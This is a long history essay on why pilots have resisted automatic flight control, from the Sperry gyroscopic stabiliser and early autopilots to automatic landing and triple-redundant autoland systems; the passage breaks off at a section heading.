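# Pilot resistance to automatic flight control, from early autopilots to AI-piloted F-16 trials

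## How a machine takes the controls, and what counts as resistance

Automatic flight control means any system that moves an aircraft's control surfaces without the pilot commanding each movement. Engineers have offered such systems to pilots since 1914. The early ones held an aeroplane level. Later ones landed airliners, kept them from stalling and pulled fighters away from the ground. Since 2022, software trained at least partly by machine learning has flown F-16 fighters in tests. Pilots adopted some of these systems and now use them on nearly every flight. They refused others, switched them off, overpowered them in the air or fought them through their unions, in some cases for decades.

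Whether a pilot had good reason to resist depends largely on what the machine could do to the aircraft. The usual term for this is authority, which covers how far a system may move the controls and whether the pilot or the system prevails when their inputs conflict. An override occurs when either the pilot or the system cancels or overpowers the other's input.

### The autopilot loop

An aeroplane rotates about three axes. Elevators on the tail raise and lower the nose (pitch), ailerons on the wings bank the aircraft (roll), and the rudder swings the nose left and right (yaw). A pilot flying by hand notices that a wing has dropped, moves the stick, watches the wing come up and centres the stick again. An autopilot automates this cycle of sensing and correcting. Aircraft Systems Tech's *Autopilot Components* (2017) describes a type in which gyroscopes send an electrical signal to a computer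 or amplifier when the attitude or heading changes. The amplifier then drives a servo, which turns the signal into mechanical force on the control surface. Each axis has its own servo.

Between sensing and moving comes a comparison. The computer subtracts the measured value from the desired one and commands a movement in proportion to the difference. For pitch, the simplest version is:

elevator deflection = K × (desired pitch − measured pitch)

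K is the gain, which the designer chooses. With a gain of 0.5, a nose 4 degrees too low produces 2 degrees of "up" elevator. As the nose rises, the difference shrinks and the elevator returns towards neutral. If the gain is too high, the nose overshoots and swings up and down, so designers usually add a term that opposes the motion in proportion to how fast the nose is moving.

Steering to a compass heading adds a second loop around this one. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, describes a pilot turning a knob to 270 degrees. The system reads the present heading and bank, works out the direction and size of the turn, and picks a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. The servos then move the control surfaces to reach that angle. The loop doesn't check whether 270 degrees was a sensible choice. An autopilot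 in heading mode will hold the heading until the fuel runs out. If the pilot sets a rate of climb beyond the engine's power, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall.

Even this simple autopilot can work against the pilot. If the pilot pushes on the controls while it is holding an altitude, the autopilot reacts to the push as a disturbance and adjusts the trim (the setting that holds a steady force on the controls) against it. The FAA tells pilots to leave the autopilot alone or disconnect it, and never to "help" it, because in "more than a few events" pilots who did so lost control completely and crashed.

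### Fly-by-wire

In the first decades of flight, pilots moved the control surfaces by muscle power, through cables and pushrods. Faster and heavier aircraft needed hydraulic power to boost the pilot's effort. Fly-by-wire removes the direct linkage. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Fly-by-Wire* defines it as a system in which electronic circuits carry the pilot's inputs to the motors that move the surfaces. In digital fly-by-wire, those inputs pass through a computer.

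On 25 May 1972, the research pilot Gary Krier made the first flight to depend completely on electronic controls, according to NASA's *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire Aircraft* (2002). He flew an F-8 Crusader, a navy fighter, in which engineers had replaced the entire mechanical control system with wires and a flight computer from the Apollo programme. If that computer failed, he had a second electronic system to fall back on, but no control cables. He and his colleagues never needed the backup system in flight.

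With cables, a pull on the stick moves the elevator, but digital fly-by-wire turns the pull into a number, which the software combines with readings of speed and attitude before it commands any movement. Designers can therefore program the software to pass on the pilot's input unchanged, soften it or cap it. The F-8 team tried more than one of these approaches, including an angle-of-attack limiter, which caps the angle between the wing and the oncoming air because the wing stalls beyond a certain angle. They also worked on pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot over-controls and each correction feeds the next swing. The prototype space shuttle *Enterprise* oscillated this way while landing in 1977. NASA reproduced the problem on the F-8, then developed and tested a filter to suppress it.

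In exchange, pilots got more manoeuvrable aircraft. A computer can make corrections more often than a human can, so designers could leave out features that made an aircraft stable but slow to manoeuvre. But if an aircraft is unstable without its computer, the pilot can no longer resist the machine in one of the oldest ways, by switching it off and flying by hand.

### Who prevails when pilot and machine disagree

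An ordinary autopilot flies only when the pilot engages it. The pilot chooses the heading and can disconnect the system at will, and a pilot who dislikes it can leave it off.

Some systems only warn the pilot. A terrain warning system sounds an alarm when the aircraft is heading for the ground, but leaves the pilot to fly the escape manoeuvre. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground because they don't notice the danger or notice it too late. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, credit these systems with a large part in reducing such accidents and explain why the gains levelled off. Pilots turn off a warning that sounds too often. An unconscious or disoriented pilot cannot respond to one, and a pilot who does respond may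 misread the alarm or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

A limiter, by contrast, leaves the pilot flying and intervenes only at a set boundary. With an angle-of-attack limiter, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets only as much nose-up movement as the limit allows. On airliners, this idea has developed into envelope protection, a set of limits that keep the aircraft from stalling, flying too fast or being overstressed, whatever the pilot commands.

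Finally, a system may take over without the pilot asking it to. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control at the last moment, pulls the fighter away from the ground and returns control to the pilot.

Researchers often place such systems on a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which came out of work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At level 1, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. Over the next levels, the computer moves from offering options, to acting with the human's approval, to acting unless the human objects in time. At level 7, it does the whole job and must tell the human what it did. At level 10, it decides both whether to do the job and whether to tell the human. Koltai, Ho and colleagues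 presented this scale to test pilots who had flown Auto GCAS in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (2014).

The scale ranks systems by who decides and who is kept informed. It doesn't cover whether pilots can overpower the machine once it has started to move, which matters a good deal to them. Two systems could both be at level 7 even if the pilot could overpower only one of them by pushing firmly on the stick.

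### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust here is an attitude, the pilot's willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does. Reliance is the behavior of leaving the system on and letting it act. Acceptance is narrower, since it means choosing to use a system that the pilot could refuse or switch off.

The distinction between attitude and action comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), the source of much of the field's vocabulary. In their model, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, because workload, time pressure and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect it.

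How often pilots leave a system on is weak evidence of what they think of it, and a questionnaire about trust is a weak guide to what they will do. Suppose a squadron commander orders every pilot to leave a collision avoidance system switched on, and one pilot obeys despite believing that it will some day pull up at the wrong moment. That pilot relies on the system without trusting it, and has not accepted it either, having had no choice. Another pilot may trust the autopilot completely and still fly a sudden emergency by hand because there is no time to set it up.

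Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does, and how dependably), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. For a pilot, purpose can matter as much as performance. A first officer who suspects that the airline bought a system to cut a pilot from the crew has reason to be wary of it, however reliable it is.

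Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that good calibration is specific. A well-calibrated pilot might trust an autopilot to hold altitude in cruise but watch it closely on an approach in gusting wind. There is also little reason to think that pilots as a group are averse to automation. Lee and See cite a 1996 experiment by Victor Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

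In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or under-use "disuse". Misuse includes relying on a system for more than it was built to do. Lee and See give examples from outside the cockpit as well as inside it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that might have helped them.

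According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which designers cause by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in 10,000 comes dangerously close to the ground, and that a warning system sounds on 99 per cent of those flights and on 1 per cent of safe ones. Over a million flights, it will sound on 99 of the 100 dangerous flights and on 9,999 of the safe ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, despite the system's low error rates, so a crew that learns to ignore it is responding to its own experience.

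Pilots also complain of nuisance activations, which are warnings or takeovers that come when the pilot sees no need for them. An engineer might not count these as false alarms, because the system may be working as designed. A fighter pilot who has seen the ridge ahead and means to clear it by a small margin will regard an early warning as a nuisance, and will object more to an early takeover.

Besides use, misuse and disuse, Parasuraman and Riley describe automation abuse, in which designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. They argue that abuse can itself produce disuse, which puts part of the responsibility for a switched-off machine outside the cockpit. The term disuse needs care because it implies that the automation would have helped, and several of the historical disputes were about whether it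 would.

### The forms resistance takes

Pilots resist most visibly by turning off a system they find useless or irritating, as they have done with terrain warnings. They can also leave a system running and override it in flight, by pushing against it or disconnecting it in the middle of a manoeuvre.

Much resistance takes place on the ground. Air forces and airlines can refuse to buy a system or fund its development, which may stop it more surely than anything a pilot does in the air. Koltai and colleagues heard in interviews that combat systems often get funded ahead of safety systems. They also encountered the idea that "CFIT [controlled flight into terrain] weeds out the weak", which implies that good pilots do not crash and so do not need the machine. Airline pilots, unlike fighter pilots, have unions that can bargain, lobby regulators and threaten to strike over the size of cockpit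 crews.

Koltai and colleagues recorded gossip, prompted by the crash of an aircraft without Auto GCAS, that the system did not work. They also met pilots who had flown a different system and believed it was Auto GCAS. Some of this misinformation came from honest confusion over acronyms and similar names, but the researchers allow that opponents of the system may have spread some of it. Gossip matters because, according to Lee and See, people who have never used a system base their initial trust in it on its reputation, which includes gossip.

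It would be odd to count temporary distrust as resistance, since a test programme exists to find out whether a system can be trusted. The test pilots and engineers in both Auto GCAS studies spoke of "healthy skepticism", a professional habit of not trusting a new system until it has proved itself. Niedober and colleagues report that the engineers' distrust faded as the system kept working and the data came in.

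### Three explanations for it

Engineers tend to explain pilots' resistance as distrust of a machine that is better than the pilots believe. If they are right, test results and accident records should favour the machine, and pilots should come to accept it as they fly with it, without any change to its design.

Alternatively, the pilots may be right that the machine is not good enough. It may pull up too early, fail in bad weather, or sound warnings so often that pilots ignore them. If so, more exposure should harden their opinion, and they should change their minds only after engineers have changed the machine. It can be difficult to tell which explanation applies, because operators do misjudge automation. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the usefulness of the automatic and manual alternatives as one cause of both misuse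 and disuse. A pilot's low opinion of a system is therefore evidence about the system, but it needs checking against the record.

The remaining explanation is that crew members are protecting their jobs or status. A machine may threaten a crew member's post, or the standing of people admired for doing by hand what the machine now does. One sign of this motive is that they keep objecting even when the machine performs well. Koltai and colleagues found a mild case among test pilots who thought Auto GCAS would benefit their colleagues but said they would not need it themselves.

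These explanations can all apply to the same pilot at once. Someone who switches off a terrain warning may underrate it, may have put up with many pointless alarms, and may dislike the suggestion that he needs it. A motive also doesn't determine whether an argument is sound. A union that opposes single-pilot airliners has its members' jobs to protect, but it may still be right about what would happen if the only pilot fell ill.

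## The Sperry stabiliser and the first autopilots, 1912 to the 1940s

Before autopilots existed, designers disagreed about how much of the flying a pilot should have to do. An inherently stable aeroplane's shape and balance return it to steady flight after a gust, even if the pilot lets go of the stick. An unstable one drifts further off until the pilot corrects it. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* quotes the historian Charles Gibbs-Smith, who called the two camps the "chauffeurs" and the "airmen". The chauffeurs, mostly Europeans, had experimented with unpiloted models, which have to be stable to fly at all. They pictured the aeroplane as a winged car that only needed steering. The airmen, chiefly Otto Lilienthal in Germany and the Wright brothers in America, had started with piloted gliders and cared most about control.

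Stability conflicts with control, because a stable aeroplane resists every change of attitude, including the ones the pilot wants. The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane was unstable in pitch and sideways. According to Invention & Technology, the sideways instability was largely deliberate, an idea the brothers took from bicycles, and the pitch instability was an accident.

Many skilled pilots sided with the airmen. Jerome Hunsaker, who reported on wind-tunnel research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1916, noted that French monoplane pilots had once demanded machines with no pitch stability, because stable ones moved too violently in gusts. He concluded that the fliers' prejudice "appears to have a rational foundation". Frederick Norton and Eddie Allen, after two years of flight tests for the American government's aeronautical laboratory, wrote in 1921 that a pilot generally could not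 tell a stable machine from an unstable one, and was as happy with either if the controls were light. Pilots may therefore have disliked stable aeroplanes partly because the controls were heavy.

Orville Wright began work in 1905 on an automatic stabiliser, a machine to balance the aeroplane for the pilot. He patented it in October 1913 and demonstrated it in 17 flights on 31 December, according to Wright State University Libraries' *Wright Model E Flyer & the Collier Trophy* (2013). On the last flight he made seven turns in a row with his hands off the controls. He won the Collier Trophy, the American prize for the year's most significant contribution to aeronautics. The committee that watched him consisted of a dentist, an optometrist and one aeronautical engineer, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, so the prize is poor evidence of what working pilots thought. But Wright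 had done more than anyone to show that a pilot could control an unstable aeroplane, and his work on the stabiliser makes it hard to cast the airmen as opponents of automation.

### How the Sperry stabiliser worked

Lawrence Sperry was the son of Elmer Sperry, whose company made gyrocompasses for the US Navy. In 1913, with the Navy's approval, Lawrence installed a gyroscopic stabiliser in a Curtiss C-2 flying boat. According to Historic Wings (2012), a naval pilot, Lieutenant Patrick Bellinger, switched it on over Hammondsport, New York, on 30 August, took his hands off the controls and sat back. Elmer Sperry's 1914 patent application, *Aeroplane-stabilizer*, describes the design in detail, including some features that may never have flown.

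The Sperry stabiliser relied on the tendency of a spinning wheel to keep its orientation. Sperry mounted four gyroscopes on a frame hung in pivoted rings, so the frame stayed level while the aeroplane pitched and rolled around it. When a wing dropped, an arm that tilted with the aeroplane slid across a contact on the frame and closed an electrical circuit. The current engaged a clutch that connected a drum to a small windmill turning continuously in the airstream. The windmill supplied the power to wind the drum, which pulled the cables to the ailerons.

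With this alone, the ailerons would have kept moving as long as the wing was down. Sperry ran another cord from the ailerons back to the contact arm. As the ailerons moved, the cord shifted the arm until the circuit broke, which happened sooner for a small tilt than for a large one. Cords and gears thus made the ailerons move in proportion to the tilt, as in the autopilot loop of the previous section. When the wings came level, the arm slid the other way and the windmill returned the ailerons to neutral. A second set of contacts worked the elevators. The pilot still controlled the rudder, and a cam linked it to the roll control so that the mechanism would allow for a turn.

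Sperry also provided hand levers that changed the attitude the mechanism held, so the pilot could climb, descend or correct a fault without disconnecting it and did not have to "surrender entire control". A builder could also add a way to disconnect the whole system.

Sperry made an exception for the stall. A fan working against a spring measured the airspeed, and when the speed fell below a critical value, electromagnets disconnected the hand control and set the elevators for a glide. The pilot could use the hand control again once the aeroplane had regained speed. This was a form of envelope protection, decades before anyone used the term, and the pilot could not override it with the hand control. However, inserting a pin disabled the feature, and Sperry preferred to keep the ordinary control levers in the cockpit as well.

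Lawrence Sperry's own patent of May 1916 offered four modes "at the option of the pilot", from direct manual to fully automatic control. In the automatic mode the hand levers moved with the control surfaces, which he thought would help train pilots. He kept the automatic glide at low speed.

### The Paris demonstration

On 18 June 1914 the Sperrys showed the stabiliser at the Concours de la Sécurité en Aéroplane, a competition for aviation safety devices on the Seine near Paris. There were 57 entrants, and according to HistoryNet only Lawrence Sperry had a gyroscopic stabiliser. Other entries featured self-starters and improved carburettors. Sperry, who was 21, went last, with his newly hired French mechanic, Emil Cachin, as passenger.

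According to AASHTO, the association of American state transport officials, Sperry made three passes. On the first, he engaged the stabiliser and flew past the judges with both hands in the air. A well-balanced aeroplane might have flown level on a fine day without the device. On the second, Cachin climbed about seven feet out along the right wing while Sperry kept his hands off the controls. The aeroplane began to tip under Cachin's weight, and then the stabiliser levelled it. On the third, Sperry left his seat too, and the two men waved to the crowd from opposite wings.

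Historic Wings adds that he later showed a French officer, Commandant Joseph Barrès, a take-off and landing by the stabiliser alone. That is a large claim for 1914, though Elmer Sperry's patent does describe a landing device, a long lever that hangs below the aeroplane, strikes the ground first and raises the elevators.

The jury awarded Sperry 50,000 francs, then about $10,000. William Cathcart, a leading aviation writer quoted in Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind*, declared the stabilisation of the aeroplane "an accomplished fact" and said the human factor could now be "entirely eliminated and replaced by an unerring apparatus". The magazine article *Aeroplane stabilizer* (March 1916) said the device made an aeroplane as safe from overturning as a motor car. The New York Times, however, doubted in an editorial that heavier-than-air machines would ever be as stable as even a fragile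 airship.

Cathcart's conclusion went far beyond his evidence. Sperry had shown that his machine could hold an aeroplane level in straight flight against a heavy load on one wing, but not that it could cope with a storm, a violent manoeuvre or a fault of its own. Historic Wings describes one such fault in November 1916, when Sperry accidentally knocked the gyro platform during a flying lesson off Long Island. The stabiliser kept working from the misaligned gyros and flew the aeroplane down in a curve into the bay.

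### Why the French turned it down

The French tested the stabiliser during the First World War. According to Invention & Technology, they found it too heavy and a hindrance to the rapid manoeuvres that could save a pilot in combat. The magazine covers the tests in one sentence and names neither the pilots nor the aircraft, so it is unclear how thorough the tests were or whether the pilots had made up their minds beforehand.

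Even so, the objections are consistent with the device's design. It weighed a little under 40 lb (18 kg) and measured 18 by 18 by 12 inches, according to the Enterprise Services Center's *Celebrating 100 Years of Autopilot*. A pilot who switched it off for a fight would still have carried its weight. If he left it on, it would have corrected every bank when he needed to bank hard. He could have steered with the hand levers, but each command had to pass through contacts, clutches and a windmill before it reached the ailerons.

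Elmer Sperry knew that his stabiliser had trouble with turns. He explained in his patent that a steady force in one direction would gradually tip the gyroscopic frame out of alignment, and that this was especially troublesome when an aviator descended in a series of spirals. He added an electric motor to push the frame back and a catch to hold off the springs that made the error worse. Because it needed these corrections even for a spiral descent, the stabiliser was poorly suited to dogfights.

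The French verdict therefore looks like a sound judgement about a fighter pilot's needs, and fighter pilots complained of interference again when engineers later offered them automatic ground collision avoidance. The verdict is less convincing for an aeroplane that flew straight for hours on reconnaissance or to a distant target. It did not apply to aircraft without pilots, and the Sperrys' work on those went ahead. In September 1916 their gyro system became the basis of a naval project for a winged missile. By 1918 Lawrence Sperry and Charles Kettering had produced the Kettering Bug, a pilotless flying bomb with a range of 40 miles.

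For piloted aircraft, the Sperrys and their sponsors turned to instruments that gave the pilot information and left him to act on it. These were lighter and did not interfere with manoeuvres, and many pilots preferred them. Invention & Technology says that the stabiliser languished partly because pilots expected to fly their aeroplanes themselves "rather than trust to a robot". That may well be true, but it is a later writer's summary and does not quote any pilots. After the Sperrys turned to instruments, few pilots can have had the chance to refuse a stabiliser.

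The designer Boris Korvin-Kroukovsky wrote in 1925 that even in stable aeroplanes pilots did not leave the controls for long, simply because the stick was "the best place to keep the hands on". He was describing a habit, and nothing in the remark suggests fear of the machine.

### Learning to believe a gyroscope

Pilots' resistance to gyroscopes is much easier to document for instruments than for autopilots. The turn indicator of 1917 was a gyroscope held by a spring, with a needle that leaned over when the aeroplane turned and otherwise stood upright. It moved no control surfaces, so it was not automatic flight control. But autopilots also depend on gyroscopes, and a pilot who thinks gyroscopes go wrong in cloud has good reason not to let one steer the aeroplane.

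In the 1920s, pilots died flying in cloud without understanding why they lost control. An aeroplane left to itself will eventually bank and turn. In a banked turn the pilot's weight presses him down into his seat, so he feels level. Then the nose drops and the speed rises. He notices the speed, concludes that he is in a dive, and pulls back on the stick. Because the aeroplane is banked, pulling back tightens the turn, the speed builds further, and he pulls harder. Unless he came out of the cloud in time to see the ground and level off, he crashed or the aeroplane broke up. Lieutenant Carl Crane of the US Army threw a blindfolded pigeon out of an aeroplane to see whether a bird could fly better without sight, and the pigeon spun out of control.

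The turn indicator would have warned these pilots, but many ignored it. A common opinion was that it worked well enough in clear air but became unreliable in cloud, showing a turn when there was none. A pilot could reasonably think this because he had seen the needle match the horizon on clear days, but in cloud it contradicted his bodily sense of motion, which had been right on his earlier flights.

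*The Man in the Machine* (Schultz and Clark, 2020) describes the research that refuted this reasoning. It is JP Clark's interview for the US Army War College with Timothy Schultz, a historian who flew the U-2 spy plane. In 1926 Major David Myers, a flight surgeon, and William Ocker, an experienced army pilot, were studying disorientation with a Bárány chair, which spins a blindfolded person until he loses his bearings. They realised that the instruments were working properly in cloud and that the pilots' sense of balance was failing, as it did in everyone, however skilled.

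That last finding mattered because some of the resistance was about status. Schultz says certain pilots saw instruments as a crutch for the less talented, and that this idea took some years to die out. The idea was hard to defend once Ocker and Myers had traced disorientation to the inner ear.

Understanding the problem was not enough to enable pilots to fly in cloud. In 1926 Charles Lindbergh, then a mail pilot, twice relied on his turn indicator in bad weather, and both times he could only climb to a safe height and bail out. He learned to trust the indicator completely and disregard his senses. While crossing the Atlantic in 1927, he twice began to fall into a spin in cloud and recovered both times by trusting it. Other pilots practised under a canvas hood in two-seat aeroplanes while a second pilot kept watch from the uncovered seat.

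Engineers also made the instruments easier to trust. In 1928 the Guggenheim Fund, a private foundation for aeronautics, set up a blind-flying laboratory with the army pilot and engineer James Doolittle as its test pilot. Doolittle thought the existing instruments inadequate and went to Elmer Sperry for better ones. One of them, the artificial horizon, has a bar that stays parallel to the real horizon behind a small silhouette of an aeroplane. Doolittle compared it to cutting a porthole through the fog. Invention & Technology points out that pilots could trust it more easily than a needle on a dial, because it resembled what they would see on a clear day. On 24 September 1929 Doolittle took off, flew a circuit and landed, all under a hood. A safety pilot in the other cockpit held up his hands during take-off and landing to show that he was not helping.

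From 1932 the US Commerce Department required instrument flying for its pilot ratings, which left professional pilots little choice. Until then, pilots who ignored the turn indicator had done so simply because they distrusted it, even though it was right. Lindbergh came to trust it without any change to the instrument, but it is harder to say how many others would have done so without Doolittle's better display or the 1932 rule.

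### The autopilot returns

Instrument flying gave pilots a new reason to want an autopilot. By the early 1930s a pilot in cloud had to watch the gauges, navigate, read a map and listen to the radio, often at the end of a long flight.

Lawrence Sperry disappeared while crossing the English Channel in fog in December 1923, and searchers found his body the following month. Historic Wings assumes that he was counting on his autopilot to get him through, but offers no evidence. His brother, Elmer Sperry Jr., took over his work.

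In 1929 he brought a new version to Long Island in a three-engined Ford transport. Time reported that the pilot had scarcely touched the controls, except at take-off and landing, on a flight from Ohio across the Alleghenies in wind and fog. The device had by then guided the aeroplane for nearly 60 hours of trials, and unlike the 1914 stabiliser it also worked the rudder. Time called it much more "quick and accurate than a sleepy pilot", and the War Department announced that the automatic pilot had arrived.

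Friction in the pivots made the heavy gyros drift slowly out of position, and an uncorrected autopilot would have held the aeroplane to a false reference. The Sperry company's A-2 autopilot used small pendulums to detect the drift and realign the gyros in flight.

The American aviator Wiley Post saw a prototype of the A-2 at the Sperry factory while he was preparing to fly around the world alone, and insisted on having it in his Lockheed Vega. He completed the flight in 1933 in less than eight days. The autopilot kept the aeroplane steady while he navigated and while he dozed. Post is a clear case of acceptance, since nobody had told him to use it, but he was an unusual customer because he had no co-pilot to take over when he needed to sleep.

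Airlines began to use the autopilot in 1934, in the Boeing 247 and the Douglas DC-2. It could not keep an aeroplane on course for hours, so pilots used it for breaks of ten or fifteen minutes. If most crews used it this way, their reliance on it matched what it could do. Pilots came to call the autopilot "George", as though it were another member of the crew.

Opinion about inherently stable aeroplanes changed over the same years and for much the same reasons. Kelly Johnson, later one of America's best-known aircraft designers, wrote in 1935 that flying an unstable machine took constant work at the controls and was "very nerve-wracking and tiring". He added that in cloud it was a great comfort to know the aeroplane would hold its course if the pilot let go. Invention & Technology attributes the shift to longer flights, higher landing speeds and radio work that took pilots' hands off the stick.

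The A-2 was a better machine than the stabiliser the French had tested, but the pilots who adopted it also had different work to do, so neither fading prejudice nor better machinery fully explains why they accepted it. An airline pilot in 1934 could welcome an autopilot without thinking that a fighter pilot in 1916 had been wrong to fly without one.

Senior officers had their own reasons for wanting automation. Schultz and Clark recount that in 1937 General Henry "Hap" Arnold, angry at reports of accidents caused by carelessness and pilot error, called for the Army Air Corps to give the human flyer a lesser role and the "mechanical pilot" a greater one. During the Second World War the air forces trained tens of thousands of airmen, and General Ira Eaker complained that these "green kids" made mistakes that he and other generals never would have. A machine that flew the same way every time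 appealed to commanders with such inexperienced airmen, whatever pilots thought of it.

### Who flies the bombing run

Pilots of American heavy bombers had a different grievance, which was that they did not fly the aeroplane during the bombing run. A bombsight of the period could hit a target only if the aeroplane flew steadily along the right path, and it was the bombardier, looking through the sight, who could see that path. Engineers therefore connected the Norden bombsight to the C-1 autopilot. As the bombardier adjusted the sight to keep it on the target, the sight sent course corrections to the autopilot, which turned the bomber.

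Raymond O'Mara's doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The socio-technical construction of precision bombing* (2011), examines how crews shared the work of flying, navigating and bombing with these machines. He argues that the technology created conflict by giving crew members varying degrees of control over the aircraft. The conflict was settled in the pilot's favour because the military had given him command of the aeroplane, so he remained in charge even while the bombardier was steering.

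A pilot could have trusted the C-1 completely and still disliked this arrangement, because the autopilot gave control of his aeroplane to the bombardier. Better gyros would not have removed that objection. The case for giving the bombardier control was also weaker than the publicity suggested. The historian Stephen McFarland, whose work HistoryNet reviews, found that the Norden sight was never accurate enough to deserve its reputation for being able to drop a bomb into a pickle barrel.

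## Automatic landing in airliners and on the Moon

By the 1930s airline pilots routinely flew through cloud, with an autopilot keeping the plane on the radio beam from the next airport. Landing in fog was much harder. TIME's *Transport* column reported that United Airlines had announced a workable method of blind landing that produced 24 perfect landings in every 25 attempts. At that rate, an airline that lands many times a day would often have imperfect landings, and near the ground in fog a pilot has only seconds to notice a problem.

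### Talked down, or following a beam

After the Second World War, Americans argued over two ways of guiding a pilot to a runway he could not see. The instrument landing system (ILS) transmits two radio beams from the airport, one marking the runway's centreline and the other the slope down to it. A cockpit instrument shows how far the aircraft has strayed from each, and the pilot steers back. In a ground controlled approach (GCA), only the controller can see the glidepath, as a former controller explains in AOPA's *Turbine*. The controller watches the aircraft on radar and tells the pilot by radio which way to turn and how fast to descend.

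Like automatic flight control, ground controlled approach and the instrument landing system (ILS) raised the question of who should direct the landing, although neither system moved the controls. The US Navy made the first ground controlled approach in December 1942, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Ground Controlled Approach in Gander*. The armed forces used the method with much success, and many of its users urged civil aviation to adopt it. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), then the American regulator, preferred ILS.

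The argument reached Congress amid a series of fatal airline crashes. In early 1947 TIME's *Transport* column counted 74 deaths in American airline crashes in four months. In April the CAA approved GCA for commercial aircraft for the first time, allowing Pan American to use it at Gander, Newfoundland. In July a House subcommittee called for a single landing system and recommended that the CAA stop installing ILS equipment, according to official entries reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

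The CAA still kept ILS as its main system. According to FAA's *Radar Departure Control*, GCA was available at only four test airports, and only when a controller offered it or a pilot asked for it. Controllers practised by offering it to civilian pilots in good weather. Controllers at LaGuardia in New York reported that it had helped triple the landing rate, to 15 aircraft an hour.

Some of the pilots' dislike of GCA had little to do with its accuracy. In Air & Space's *Radar Love*, a former military controller recalls that pilots loathed letting other people "boss them around". The controller was often a young enlisted man, which probably added to their resentment. Pilots accepted GCA when the weather left no other option, and many came to hear the controller's voice as that of a fellow pilot. These were military pilots, who had less freedom to refuse than airline captains did.

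Airports eventually used both ILS and GCA. The pilot flew the ILS beam, and at many airports a GCA operator monitored the approach. But the pilot still had to see the ground before descending below a set height. TIME's *Science* column wrote that this quick change from instruments to eyesight "separates the men from the boys". To make it easier, the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, demonstrated a new pattern of approach lights at Newark, which would help a pilot land by hand once he could see them.

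### How an airliner lands itself

Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, called automatic landing the next major step after the general adoption of the instrument landing system (ILS). The ILS beams could not guide an aircraft all the way to the runway, because nearby buildings reflected and disturbed them. According to Mentour Pilot's *Blind Faith*, they lost accuracy below about 200 feet. The British government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) therefore had to connect the beams to the autopilot in a way that let the pilot disengage it at any point.

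In an automatic landing, the autopilot first keeps the aircraft on the two beams while an autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the speed. Near the ground, other sensors take over. Charnley's *Blind Landing* describes BLEU's early system, in which magnetic cables guided the aircraft along the runway's centreline and a radio altimeter measured its height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Earlier experimenters had used barometric altimeters, which infer height from air pressure and were never accurate enough. Engineers later improved the ILS transmitters until the cables were unnecessary.

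Next comes the flare, in which the aircraft raises its nose and slows its descent so that the wheels touch gently. A common rule makes the rate of descent proportional to the height:

rate of descent = height ÷ T

If the descent rate equals height divided by T, and T is 5 seconds, an aircraft descends at 10 feet per second when it is 50 feet up and at 2 feet per second when it is 10 feet up. An aircraft that followed this rule exactly would never touch down, because its descent rate would approach zero as its height did. Designers therefore set the curve to level off slightly below the runway.

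In a crosswind, an aircraft approaches with its nose pointing partly into the wind and has to swing into line with the runway just before touchdown. Pilots call this kicking off the drift. BLEU's engineers automated this too, and a member of the unit recalls in *The development of Automatic Landing* that a Canberra jet bomber was landing automatically, with autothrottle, by March 1958. An earlier Canberra in the programme had crashed after an engine failure, killing its pilot, Les Coe, and the scientist in charge, Joe Birkle.

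### Why two autopilots were not enough

Britain's Air Registration Board, which certified airliners, set a target of no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, roughly a tenth of the rate for manual landings at the time. Engineers had to calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, because even a thousand test landings a day would take 27 years to reach ten million.

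If an autopilot failed once in 1,000 hours, and any failure in the last 30 seconds before touchdown were fatal, the chance of a fatal failure on each landing would be about 8 in a million, or about 80 times the target.

A second autopilot doesn't solve the problem by itself. If one commands nose up and the other nose down, a comparator can detect the disagreement but can't identify which is wrong. The safe response is to disconnect both and return control to the pilot. Engineers call such a system fail-passive, because a failure does not itself throw the aircraft off course. The pilot can finish the landing by hand on a clear day, but in thick fog he suddenly has control of an aircraft a few feet above a runway he can't see.

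With three channels, the comparator can identify a faulty one by its disagreement with the other two and disconnect it. The remaining two complete the landing, which makes the system fail-operational. On the same figures, the chance that two of the three fail within the 30 seconds is about 1 in 5 billion. This calculation is valid only if the channels fail independently. A shared power supply, a design error common to all three or a distorted beam would invalidate it. If a fail-operational system loses this capability, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), part of the European regulator's current rules, requires it to continue as a fail-passive system.

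Hawker Siddeley built the Trident, a British three-engined airliner, with a triplicated automatic landing system. With two plain channels, a pilot had to be able to rescue the landing in fog if one failed, but with three, the system could handle a single failure without him.

### What persuaded the airline pilots

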